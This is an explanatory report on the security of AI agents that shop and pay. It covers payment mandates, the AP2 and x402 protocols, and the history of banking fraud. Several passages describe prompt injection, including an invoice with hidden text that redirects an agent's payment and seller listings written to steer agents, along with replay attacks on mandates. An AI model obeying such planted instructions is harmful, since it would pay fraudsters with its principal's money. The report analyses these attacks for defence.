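# How AI agents that buy, pay and contract change the security of an economy

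## What changes when software agents make the purchases

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, an ordering system or a payment account. In 2025 and 2026, technology companies, card networks and banks began trying out agents that choose products, agree on terms and send payments. The person or firm an agent acts for is called its principal.

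*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), traces AI in payments to the 1980s, when American Express used a system of "if–then" rules to help authorize card purchases. Neural networks that scored payments for signs of fraud followed in the 1990s. These systems judged payments that a person had already started, whereas an agent can start the payment itself. The note describes this change as a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay".

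That change matters for whole economies as well as single shoppers. If people and firms make many of their transactions through agents, does the economy become easier to attack and slower to recover from attacks or faults?

### One purchase, made twice

Davidovic and Tourpe give the example of someone who wants the newest book on a subject from whichever shop sells it cheapest. Suppose first that she buys it herself. She searches the web, opens three shops, glances at the reviews and picks one. She types in her card number, her bank's app asks her to approve a payment of £18 to a named shop, and she taps yes. The card network carries the request and her bank pays the shop's bank. Any of the information in the search results, shop pages and reviews may be false, and a thief might steal her card number or phone. But she keeps the authority to pay until the last screen, and her approval covers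 only one payment.

Many shoppers already ask a chatbot for advice before they reach that screen, which gives fraudsters a new target. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank, gives the example of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley. After the company went into administration and its website disappeared, fraudsters put up copies of the site. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that ChatGPT was listing some of the copies when answering shopping questions. A shopper who followed one of these links had received bad advice, but she could still look at the site, feel uneasy and leave.

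Suppose she hands the whole job to an agent. She gives it the subject, a ceiling of £25 and a month to find the book, and she approves those limits once. Her approval is a mandate, a signed digital record of what the principal has authorized an agent to buy or pay. The Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (2026), an article in the German central bank's monthly report, compares such limits to the mandate behind a direct debit.

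The agent reads the same shop pages and reviews that she would have read, but its language model receives both her instructions and the shops' text as words, and it may act on the wrong ones. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. A false review can mislead a person about a book, while a sentence planted in the same review might change which shop an agent pays.

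Her authority also lasts longer. It now covers any shop for a month, and she scrutinises the spending when she sets the limits rather than when the agent pays. Anyone who gains control of the agent during that month can spend whatever the mandate still allows. That is £25 for a reader buying one book, but it could be a large share of the purchasing budget for a manufacturer whose agent reorders parts.

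Buying through an agent also adds new software suppliers: the company that trained the language model, the company that runs the agent, a cloud host, the makers of the connections to each shop and perhaps a service that stores the buyer's payment details. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that agents that rely on outside services may need bank credentials, card numbers or the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet, which puts a great deal of sensitive data in one vulnerable place. They also describe payment companies that avoid part of this danger by letting an agent use a pre-approved card without access to the card number.

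A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something in, take something out or change what the system does. The agent's purchase has some points that the woman's did not, but it may also lack some of hers. She no longer types her card number into a web form, and an agent could check every seller against a register. Counting these points is therefore little help in judging which purchase is safer without also counting how often attackers exploit them.

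How much an agent's purchase differs from a person's depends on how much the principal delegates. At low autonomy, as the Bundesbank describes it, the user sets the amount and means of payment, and the agent only triggers the payment. At high autonomy, the agent chooses the means, timing and route of payment, and in the extreme case it pays in response to a signal from other software, without the user's involvement. Most of the security argument concerns agents with high autonomy.

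### Intent, authorization and settlement

A language model samples its output from probabilities, so the same request can produce different results, but a payment system has to give the same answer every time because banks and courts rely on it. Davidovic and Tourpe propose a three-layer design that keeps the model separate from the payment system.

In the intent layer, the agent turns a wish ("the newest book on this subject, under £25") into a structured request that names a seller, an item and a price. The agent searches, compares and negotiates here, but no money moves. The authorization layer then applies fixed rules to check whether the request fits the mandate, whether it comes from the agent that the principal authorized, and whether the payee appears on a sanctions list. A request that fails goes back to the agent or stops. The settlement layer carries out approved requests exactly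 as instructed. It uses a payment rail, the system that moves the money, such as a card network, an instant bank transfer scheme or a blockchain. Settlement becomes final at a certain point, after which nobody can reverse the payment.

Davidovic and Tourpe offer this as a principle of good design, not a description of every existing system. Under it, an erratic model can propose a foolish payment but cannot make one. The protection depends on the rules between the proposal and the payment, and those rules check the request, not how the agent arrived at it. RUSI imagines a very small business whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent obeys. The amount is within the limit and the request comes from the authorised agent, so a rule that checks only those two things allows the payment.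 A rule that allowed payment only to bank details the business had already verified would have stopped it. RUSI likewise distinguishes authority to pay known suppliers at verified details from wider discretion to choose who gets paid.

The layers can contain an agent's mistakes, but they also narrow what it may do. That makes the agent less useful, since much of its appeal is that it finds sellers its principal has never heard of. Davidovic and Tourpe add that separating the layers shifts the risk from errors in individual transactions to the behaviour of the system as a whole. For example, a thousand payments may each satisfy a mandate and still arrive at one bank in the same minute.

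### The question, without coordination

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure at one firm disrupts services the wider economy needs. If a hijacked agent empties a café's account, the café has suffered a crime. The risk becomes systemic if thousands of accounts could empty in one morning, or if banks and suppliers could stop serving people who never used an agent.

Some arguments about AI risk assume that AI systems can coordinate with one another better than people can. The question here is whether routing transactions through agents makes an economy easier to attack and slower to recover even if agents lack this ability. Arguing that it does would require weaker assumptions, because nobody would have to show that agents can conspire.

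Coordination means agents acting together towards a shared aim by communication or agreement. If the buying agents of four timber merchants exchange messages and agree that none will bid above a certain price, they have coordinated. Correlated failure means many agents failing together because they share a weakness or an input, without any communication or agreement between them. Suppose the agents of four thousand merchants all use one service to check suppliers' bank details, and a faulty update makes the service reject genuine accounts. All the agents would stop paying their suppliers on the same morning.

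A 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs could drift into manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to each other's moves, without communicating. This behaviour is hard to classify because it is neither an agreement nor a shared fault. It may matter a good deal for markets, but the case for worrying about purchasing agents doesn't depend on it.

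Correlated failure is a major concern for British regulators. *The Mills Review*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, argued in 2026 that as AI moves from recommending to acting, risks shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. Firms rely on similar models, datasets and providers, so a change or failure in a widely used one could spread quickly, according to *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, also raised concerns. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks that automated decisions could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even where each system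 does what its owner intended. Both bodies were describing what could happen, and neither reported a crisis that agents had caused.

### Five claims inside one

The statement that agents make an economy more fragile contains five claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

| Claim | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More ways in | Attackers succeed more often because an agent's purchase offers them more openings | Attacks succeed no more often, per payment, than when people buy the same things over the same rail |
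| More authority per compromise | Control of one agent gives an attacker more to spend than deceiving one person does | Mandates in real use are so narrow that typical and worst losses match those from a stolen card or a deceived payer |
| More failures at once | One flaw or one bad input harms many principals together | Agents fail on different inputs and at different times, or share no more than banks and shops already share |
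| Less time to react | Damage spreads before anyone can stop it | Automatic checks catch bad payments at least as fast as agents send them |
| Harder recovery | Tracing payments, returning money and resuming trade take longer | Signed mandates and logs speed up tracing and refunds, and firms can quickly go back to ordering by hand |

Each test compares agents with people, who are fairly easy to fool. In authorized push payment fraud, for example, a criminal deceives the payer into sending the money, and no AI agent needs to be involved. Showing that someone can trick an agent is therefore weak evidence that agents are less secure than people. An agent that pays one forged invoice in a thousand may still do better than an overworked bookkeeper. A useful experiment would give both the same invoices and compare their losses per payment.

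Even if agents give attackers more ways in and more authority per compromise, the economy could suffer nothing worse than extra fraud. Banks and insurers absorb fraud every day when it arrives at a fairly steady rate, but they cannot easily absorb a year's worth in an afternoon. The case for systemic risk therefore depends more on the claim that agents will fail simultaneously than on the other two claims. If agents fail independently, most of that case no longer holds, however often each one fails.

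Time and recovery determine how far a shared failure spreads. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval of large payments, but concede that it will not be enough when time is short or many failures arrive together, and that waiting for approval can itself leave a bank short of cash when it needs it. Software can refuse a payment as quickly as it can send one, so speed reduces safety only where payments are sent automatically but a person has to stop them.

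Davidovic and Tourpe's table lists similar risks: a larger attack surface, correlated behaviour, execution at machine speed and payments that nobody can trace to a clear authorization. For each, they ask who would be harmed. Fraud through a weakly protected agent first harms users and payment companies. If many agents pay at the same moment, the payment system itself comes under strain, with shortages of cash during the day and delayed settlement. The table is carefully reasoned, but it contains no measurements of how often any of this occurs.

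### How much people and firms delegate today

Shops and payment companies already offer products that can complete a purchase, including payment. Amazon's "Buy for Me" visits other companies' websites and completes an order on the customer's behalf. But Davidovic and Tourpe described adoption as early and limited in April 2026. They wrote that most existing services still helped people find and compare products, and that humans usually approved the final purchase. In September, the Bundesbank likewise judged that payments by agents had only a small market share and that most of the services were at an early stage of development.

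The most detailed figures cover financial firms in Britain and come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. According to *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), by the technology news site DIGIT, 196 firms replied and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the questions about agents.

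| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The sample is small, the data are self-reported, and the bottom row represents about two firms. One firm can appear in several rows. Each firm counts equally, so a bank with one small pilot weighs as much as a bank with hundreds of agents, and the percentages don't show what share of decisions or money agents handle.

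In the same survey, no more than 9% of firms used agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within the coming year. The most widely deployed agents were for office productivity and writing code. Large trading firms are also cautious. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

There is less data on consumers. RUSI cites the British department store John Lewis, which said in September 2026 that searches from AI agents had risen to 2.5%, from 0.3% a year earlier. The News International's *UK retailer John Lewis sees 8-fold rise in AI shopping* (2026) gives the same numbers as the share of customers who search for products with tools such as ChatGPT. Searches by agents are not the same as customers using AI tools, and neither figure measures purchases. The figures are evidence that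 shoppers at this one retailer ask AI for help much more often than they did a year earlier, though from a very low starting level.

No source here describes an economy that already depends on purchasing agents. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee considers agents' use in systemically important financial functions still limited. The Bank of England expects that to change. Its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, an April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, said that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deployed more advanced AI. By November, its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was linking more sophisticated agents, and recent failures to control them, to a growing threat from cyberattacks and operational faults.

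So little has been delegated to agents so far that loss records cannot yet settle any of the five claims. The evidence has to come from experiments on agents and from earlier cases where banks and markets handed decisions to machines.

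## How earlier computerization of banking moved fraud and outages

Banks began automating steps of a payment decades before AI agents could make one. Cash machines took over from tellers who could look at the customer, and transfer software took over from clerks who read each order before sending it. Thieves adapted each time. Court judgments, academic research and the banks' own figures show where fraud moved once a person stopped checking, and how much money thieves got, though these cases cannot be used to predict how AI agents will fare.

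### Cash machines and the people around them

A cash machine checks a card and a PIN instead of relying on a teller's judgement. Banks used encryption to protect PINs, and their equipment suppliers prepared for criminals as skilled as a government codebreaking agency. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Ross Anderson (1993), a computer scientist at Cambridge University, investigated how thieves had actually stolen money through cash machines. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and drew on his own experience of designing encryption equipment for banks.

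Most of the thefts needed no codebreaking. Thieves looked over customers' shoulders, took cards from the post, set up fake payment terminals or worked for the bank. Anderson also listed many technical weaknesses in the banks' encryption, but only two had led to losses, and he thought both could equally be called mistakes in how the banks had set up their systems.

One bank required two employees to work together when handling unissued cards and PINs, and annual thefts stayed low. The bank then abolished the rule by circular to save money, and losses rose tenfold. The change had nothing to do with encryption. Restoring the rule would have been easy, but the managers who saw the losses kept quiet because the order had come from a protégé of the deputy managing director.

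In another case, a bank clerk issued an extra card on the account of a woman in Hastings and used it to make 43 withdrawals of £200. A quirk in the bank's software let him keep the withdrawals off the statements posted to her home. When she complained, the bank trusted its records over her word, and it discovered the thefts only because the clerk confessed.

Italy had a worse problem than Britain, losing almost 0.5% of the money its cash machines paid out. Most Italian machines worked offline and had no record of what other machines had just paid, so thieves with copies of the same card could withdraw from several at once. A bank can close this gap by connecting every machine to a central computer that checks the balance before each withdrawal. But a fault in the central computer can then stop every machine, whereas offline machines would keep working.

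Enforcing the spending limit in an agent's mandate presents a similar choice. If two shops can each check a £25 limit without knowing what the other has charged, the agent can spend £50 in total. If every shop has to check with one central service, an outage there stops every purchase.

One of Anderson's cases comes close to the correlated failures that worry regulators today. One make of cash machine had a test code that made it pay out ten banknotes. A bank printed the code in its branch manual, and three years later a sudden run of losses began, which continued until all the banks that used the machine had installed a software patch.

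Anderson's evidence is limited because he was advising customers who were suing the banks, and he did not count frauds by cause. He could also describe only frauds that had come to light, so he would have missed a thief who broke a cipher without leaving a trace. He found some support outside banking when a senior scientist at the US National Security Agency, after hearing him speak in 1993, said that the vast majority of security failures arise in the details of implementation. In *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, Anderson (2015) recalled that the lawsuit involved 2,000 people seeking £2 million in refunds from 13 banks. These losses were painful for the customers but too small to threaten a bank.

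### Genuine passwords, false orders

Two later thefts involved much larger sums. The thieves used genuine passwords to send orders that the banks' systems accepted as valid, so again they did not need to break any encryption.

In 1994, Citibank's institutional customers could order transfers from a terminal in their own offices. According to *R v Governor of Brixton Prison, ex parte Levin* (1997), the House of Lords' ruling on the extradition of the Russian software engineer Vladimir Levin, two of a customer's employees had to approve each request with separate passwords. Citibank's computers then processed the payment automatically. The evidence against Levin included 40 transfers, totaling $10.7 million, that the customers said they had never authorized.

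Citibank had kept a two-person check, but its software could check only passwords. To the computer, one man with two passwords was two employees.

Harmon (1995), in *Hacking Theft of $10 Million From Citibank Revealed*, reported the bank's statement that it had recovered all but $400,000 of the stolen money. The trade site Tech Monitor, which puts the total at $12 million, explains that Citibank noticed the fraud after the first $400,000 and let later transfers go through so that it could trace the thieves. The bank went to the FBI in July and stopped the transfers in October. If that account is right, most of the money moved while the bank was watching. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, Citibank was then moving about half a trillion dollars a day through these systems, so the 40 transfers come to roughly 0.002% of one day's traffic.

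In February 2016, thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. The bank held dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent payment orders over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to instruct one another. An article on the security site Vulners says that the attackers got in through a badly configured network switch and stole the credentials needed to order transfers. Over a weekend they sent about three dozen requests. The New York Fed processed four of them, which moved money to accounts in the Philippines.

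SWIFT delivered these messages as it was supposed to. A valid message proved only that somebody had used Bangladesh Bank's credentials, not that the bank wanted to make the payment. A signed mandate has the same limitation if an attacker takes over the agent that holds it.

The thieves also needed a way to get the money out. In a lawsuit, Bangladesh accused a Philippine bank, Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation, and eight of its officers of conspiring with casino operators and the hackers, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes the theft to a North Korean hacking team.

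In June 2016, American regulators told banks to review their protection against fraudulent transfers, as Fortune's *U.S. Regulators Join FBI In Warning Banks on Cyber Threats* (2016) reported. The money in the theft case was taken over a weekend, but the case was still open more than ten years later. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026) reported in November that investigators had missed the deadline for submitting their findings a hundred times.

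### Chips and the move to remote fraud

Security fixes also change what thieves do. Older bank cards stored their details on a magnetic stripe that criminals could copy onto a fake card. Chips are much harder to copy, and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) credits them with a fall in counterfeit card fraud that began in 2008. UK Finance, a trade body, collects its figures from British banks and card companies. In the table, remote fraud means using stolen card details to buy something online, by phone or by post.

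| Fraud on UK-issued cards | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, losses | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Counterfeit cards, cases | 108,597 | 18,477 |
| Remote purchases, losses | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| Remote purchases, cases | 1,437,832 | 3,196,962 |
| All card fraud, losses | £618.1m | £594.9m |
| All card fraud, per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |

(UK Finance prints the ratio behind the last row without a unit, but only a percentage fits the size of British card spending.)

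The table only partly supports the common account that chips drove thieves online. Counterfeit losses fell by 87% and the number of remote frauds more than doubled, but the money lost to remote fraud hardly changed. Remote purchases already made up 70% of card losses in 2016, so much of any shift must have happened before the table begins. Shopping was also moving online, so remote fraud would probably have grown even without chips. The clearest sign of displacement is that criminals typically use the remaining counterfeit cards in countries that have not yet adopted chips.

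Banks responded to remote fraud with one-time passcodes, which customers must enter to approve a purchase. Criminals now persuade customers to share the codes. Even so, the average loss per remote fraud fell from £300 to £132 over the same period, which UK Finance partly credits to the codes and similar checks.

### When the customer sends the money

In 2018, criminals deceived Fiona Philipp and her husband into having Barclays transfer £700,000 from her account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Her claim against the bank reached the UK Supreme Court as *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*. In this type of fraud, called authorized push payment fraud, the real customer orders the payment, so better passwords and other checks that only verify identity do not prevent it.

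British customers lost £576.4 million to such fraud in 2025, up from £420.7 million in 2020. Faster Payments, the country's instant transfer scheme, carried 80% of the stolen money and 94% of the fraudulent payments. These figures do not establish that instant transfers caused the fraud. Comparable data begin in 2020, twelve years after the scheme opened, so we cannot compare fraud before and after its launch. Faster Payments also carries so many legitimate transfers that it would account for much of the fraud even if speed made no difference. Open Banking (2026), reporting on payments that customers start through a third party's app, found that firms saw fraud grow broadly in line with payment volumes. This anecdotal evidence suggests that wider use explains at least some of the growth.

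Faster payment removes one remedy, because a bank that learns of a fraud an hour later cannot stop money that has already arrived. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains that British payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims since October 2024. Reimbursing a victim does not recover the money from the thief.

The type of deception has also changed. In a redirection scam, the victim means to pay a real supplier, bank or official, but the criminal supplies a different account. Losses from these scams fell from about £220 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025. In other scams, the money reaches the person the victim meant to pay, but that person is a criminal, who may be selling a car that doesn't exist or shares in a fictitious fund. Losses from these scams more than doubled over the same period, from about £200 million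 to £437 million.

Banks can catch some redirection by comparing the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. UK Finance points out that such checks and warnings help much less when the payee is correctly identified and the victim trusts them. Displacement probably explains part of the change but not all of it, because losses to dishonest payees rose by almost three times as much as redirection losses fell. The timing is also unclear, because victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise what has happened, and the figures count a loss only when a bank confirms the fraud.

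Checking a payee's bank details would have stopped the forged invoice in RUSI's example, but it would not stop an agent from choosing a fraudulent shop that has a genuine account. Purchase scams, in which the buyer pays for goods that never arrive, already make up 71% of authorized push payment cases in Britain.

### A small share of payments

British payment fraud totaled £1.28 billion in 2025. Of that, £703 million was unauthorized, meaning the account holder had not approved the payment. Banks say they blocked another £1.68 billion of unauthorized fraud, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take this way.

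These are large sums, but card fraud took less than 6p of every £100 spent, and that share fell by about a third in nine years. UK Finance gives no such ratio for bank transfers. Italy's cash-machine loss rate in the early 1990s was nearly nine times the British card fraud rate of 2025. The two rates measure different things, but comparing them gives an idea of what weak controls can cost. None of the frauds described here caused a banking crisis, and the Bank of New York's 1985 computer failure, which involved no theft, came closer to causing one.

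Thieves repeatedly got around encryption by attacking the weakest step outside it, but banks also learned, and on cards at least they kept losses down as spending grew. The record therefore does not show that every new machine makes payments less safe.

Low losses may mean only that criminals have not yet taken an interest. Anderson wrote that in many countries organized crime ignored cash machines for years and losses stayed low, but the effect was dramatic once it began to target them. Agents may be in the same early period now.

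The official figures may also be wrong, because banks that turned complaints away had no good way to count them. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the figure rose in stages to one in 34,000, which is 44 times as high. Anderson guessed that the rate was one in 10,000, enough for about a quarter of regular users to experience an error at some point in their lives.

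### What kept the losses contained

Some of the protection came from limits on the size of each transaction. The clerk in Hastings had to make 43 withdrawals to steal £8,600, while the thieves at Bangladesh Bank averaged about $20 million for each payment that went through. An agent's mandate can include a limit as easily as a card can, so agents need not remove this protection. But firms might weaken it by setting high limits to avoid frequent approval requests.

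Time also helped, because Citibank had months to trace the money. Instant transfers don't allow that, whether a person or an agent makes them. But an agent also removes the moment before payment when a buyer might reconsider, and it may delay the discovery of wrong payments. Citibank's customers disowned the false transfers and the woman in Hastings complained because they knew what they had and hadn't ordered. Someone who approved a month of spending in advance is less likely to notice one wrong payment.

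Whether a payment can be reversed depends mostly on the system that carries it. Banks refund almost all victims of unauthorized card fraud, and an agent's purchase over a card network could keep much of that protection. A payment on a blockchain would lose it, because there may be nobody who can cancel the transfer.

Thieves have also struggled to turn a successful transfer into money they could spend. Levin's group moved at least $10 million, but according to Tech Monitor, Levin himself withdrew only $240,000. In 2025, UK Finance's intelligence unit recorded the disruption of 12,438 "money mules", people who let criminals pass stolen money through their accounts. Agents would leave most of this obstacle in place, because a diverted payment still has to reach an account that somebody controls.

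Variety among victims and systems is the protection most at risk. Fraudsters usually have to deceive their victims separately, which can take considerable effort. The average romance scam in Britain involves almost ten payments. Banks' systems varied too. Anderson described how IBM's early encryption products left each bank to write much of the surrounding software itself, so although the banks made plenty of mistakes, a thief who found one could often use it against only one bank. The cash machine with the test code was an exception because several banks had bought machines with the same flaw. If thousands of firms use agents built on the same few language models, text that tricks one agent may work on many others, and the thief would not have to deceive their owners one by one.

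## How payment protocols let an agent spend money

The thieves who robbed Citibank and Bangladesh Bank sent orders that passed the automatic checks, because those checks covered only passwords and credentials. Similarly, a shop that receives an order from an AI agent needs to know whether the agent is acting for a real customer, what she agreed to and how she will pay. Since 2025, technology and payment companies have published several protocols, which are shared rules for the messages that agents, shops and payment firms exchange. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is meant to include the customer's agreement in the order itself.

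### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds products, fills a basket and arranges payment. The merchant sells the goods and signs the basket. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, manages the customer's payment details and releases a token that stands in for them. The merchant's payment processor takes the payment. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the customer what she is about to authorize and records her consent.

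The shopping agent runs on a language model, and the merchant and payment firms may also use one to handle their messages. The trusted surface must not use one, and every party has to carry out its checks in ordinary code that always gives the same answer. These rules are needed because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, and so treats every agent as a possible attacker. The protocol limits what the other parties will accept from an agent rather than trying to make the agent trustworthy.

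That works best when the parties are independent, but AP2 lets one company fill several or all of the five roles. If the company that runs the agent also runs the trusted surface and the wallet, someone who breaks into that company may get past several checks at once.

AP2 uses two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network, and covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before the agent has found anything to buy, while a closed mandate authorizes one finished basket.

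### Tying the payment to one basket

Once the basket is ready, the merchant signs it, and software computes a hash of the signed basket. A hash is a short string of fixed length that changes if anyone alters even one character of the original. AP2 uses a standard hash function called SHA-256 unless the parties choose another. The closed checkout mandate and the closed payment mandate both contain the hash. A party that later receives a basket computes its hash and refuses the purchase if the result differs from the hash in the mandates.

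A thief who steals a payment mandate for a £92 pair of shoes therefore can't use it to buy a £92 gift card. The shop also can't add a delivery charge after the customer has approved the total.

The hash also lets payment firms confirm which basket they are paying for without seeing what is in it. A hash alone would give weak privacy, because prices and product codes are public and a curious firm could hash likely baskets until it found a match. AP2 therefore requires the merchant to use a type of signature that includes fresh random data, which makes the signed basket impractical to guess.

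### Running shoes under £100 this week

Suppose a runner asks her agent for shoes under £100 this week. If she stays by her phone, the agent finds a pair for £92, the shop signs the basket, and the trusted surface shows her the shoes, the shop and the total. She approves with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both closed mandates. AP2's designers acknowledge that an ordinary online checkout could often do the same job.

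The first version of AP2 focused on this case. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made while the user is absent. For these purchases, the agent needs authority before anyone knows which shoes it will buy.

The agent starts by turning her request into limits that software can check. AP2's standard limit on goods is a list of product codes, and no code means "running shoes", so the agent might list three models in her size and two shops that sell them. It sets the maximum at 9,999 pence and the expiry at midnight on Sunday. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the job, and the example in its documentation, for a $199 pair of trainers, allows an hour.

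The trusted surface shows her these limits, and once she approves them it signs two open mandates. Both contain the agent's public key. The agent keeps the matching private key, and only that key can produce signatures that match the public key, so a stranger who copies the open mandates can't use them. The open payment mandate also contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, so nobody can combine her budget with a different shopping list.

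She puts her phone away. On Thursday one of the shops cuts the price of a listed pair from £120 to £92. The agent fills a basket, the shop signs it, and the agent signs two closed mandates with its private key. The other parties then carry out their checks.

| Party | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider | Open and closed payment mandates | The signatures on both are valid, £92 is within the maximum, the shop and card are allowed, and the mandate has not expired |
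| Shop | Open and closed checkout mandates, and the payment token | The signatures on both are valid, the shoes are on her list, and the hash matches the shop's latest basket |
| Payment processor | The payment token, with the payment mandates | The mandates and token belong to this basket |

The shop and the processor finish by signing receipts. If a party cannot evaluate a limit, it must treat that limit as broken. It can then ask the runner to come back and approve the actual basket.

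At worst, a hijacked agent could use these mandates to buy her one of three pairs of shoes she had already accepted, for less than £100. In this example, an attacker would gain much less authority by hijacking the agent than by stealing her card number. However, this depends on how narrowly she set the limits, and the checks also have some gaps.

The shop checks the shopping list, even though it profits from the sale. A dishonest shop could accept a basket with the wrong shoes. The credential provider would still keep the price below £100, and if the runner noticed the mistake, she could later prove that the basket broke her limits.

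AP2 allows a user's mandate to be signed in two ways. The trusted surface can sign with a digital credential that a bank or another issuer gave the user, or the company that provides the agent can sign with its own key after getting the user's consent. The second way is simpler to set up, but the company then signs for all its customers with one key. A thief who stole that key could sign mandates in any customer's name until shops and payment firms stopped accepting it.

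Firms that reorder supplies need reusable mandates. AP2 provides for these with a schedule and a total budget. Whoever enforces the budget has to keep a running total, which Italy's offline cash machines could not do. A single credential provider can keep one easily, but if the mandate allows cards from two providers, they would need to share a total, and the specification gives no method for that.

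### Using a mandate twice

A mandate is data, so anyone who can read it can copy it. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and their colleagues at eBay (2026) looked for this kind of problem in versions of AP2 before 0.2 and found two gaps.

The first gap was replay, the reuse of a valid mandate. A signature remains valid after its first use, so a shop that checks only the signature and the expiry date will accept both orders. This can happen even when nobody is trying to steal, because agents often resend a request when the reply is slow or run several copies of a task at once. The second gap was a failure of context binding, in which a mandate meant for one task or merchant works for another. Lan and colleagues thought this most likely where many merchants receive payments through the same processor.

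They built a checking service to close both gaps. It records a one-time number from each mandate and refuses any mandate whose number it has already seen. It also compares the agent, task, merchant and purpose of each request with a hash inside the signed mandate. In simulated attacks, the standard AP2 checks stopped none of the misused mandates, while the new service stopped all of them and refused no legitimate requests.

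Those scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers compared their service with a version that made neither check. The speed measurement is more useful. At 10,000 transactions a second, checking took about 3.8 milliseconds on average, so a payment firm could hardly call preventing replay too slow. But the service refuses any payment it can't verify, so if its list of used numbers became unavailable, genuine purchases would stop too.

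Version 0.2 of AP2 fixes most of the binding problem. A hash ties each closed mandate to one basket and, if the user is absent, to one open mandate that names the agent's key. The fix for replay is weaker. An agent must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a signed receipt showing that the first one failed, unless the mandate allows repeat purchases. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject duplicates, but the rule for overlapping mandates does not require them to. The firm duty therefore falls on the agent, which the protocol's designers treat as a possible attacker.

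*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, still lists replay as a threat. It scores the severity at 6.3 out of 10 when a single agent shops and 6.7 when several agents share the work, because those agents could all use one authorization at the same moment. Both scores fall in the medium band. They assume no added safeguards and come from a scoring formula, not recorded losses.

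### Paying inside a web request

AP2 records what an agent may buy, but relies on cards or other payment systems to move the money. x402, which the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released in May 2025, moves the money itself. Its name comes from the numbered codes that web servers send in reply to requests, such as 404 for a missing page. The web's designers reserved 402 for "Payment Required", but it long had no standard use.

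*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants data from a weather service. The agent sends an ordinary web request, and the server replies with code 402 and a price, such as 0.01 USDC. (USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of one US dollar.) The agent signs a payment for that amount and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server passes the payment to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits it to a blockchain. Once the payment settles, the server sends the data. The exchange takes seconds, and the agent doesn't need an account with the weather service.

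Each payment has an amount, but the messages Li and colleagues describe contain no overall budget or record of what the principal wanted. Whoever controls the agent's signing key can spend what is in the wallet, unless the wallet's software imposes a limit. A developer can add the missing record by combining x402 with AP2, whose documentation includes a sample purchase paid for through x402.

x402 also joins two systems that run at different speeds. A web server normally answers within milliseconds. A blockchain payment becomes dependable only as the network adds further blocks of transactions after it, each of which counts as a confirmation. Before then, the network may drop the payment in favour of another version of recent events. Afterwards nobody can reverse it. A server has to choose between making the customer wait and handing over the goods early.

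### Five attacks on x402

Li and colleagues tested five attacks on their own equipment and on a public test network, where the tokens have no value. Three led to service without payment, and one led to payment without service. The fifth influences which seller the agent picks, before any payment begins.

| Attack | Cause | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Service before settlement | The server releases its product before the payment is final | Up to 5.18% of simulated purchases ended with the product delivered and the payment gone |
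| Payment used by an outsider | The signed payment doesn't specify who may submit it | The payer was charged and the server refused to deliver |
| Replay | The server keeps no record of payments it has already accepted | One payment bought 248 responses |
| Leaked copy | A web cache stores the paid response and gives it to other visitors | All 1,000 unpaid requests received the product |
| Steered choice | A seller writes its listing to attract agents | Agents chose the planted listing about 70% of the time |

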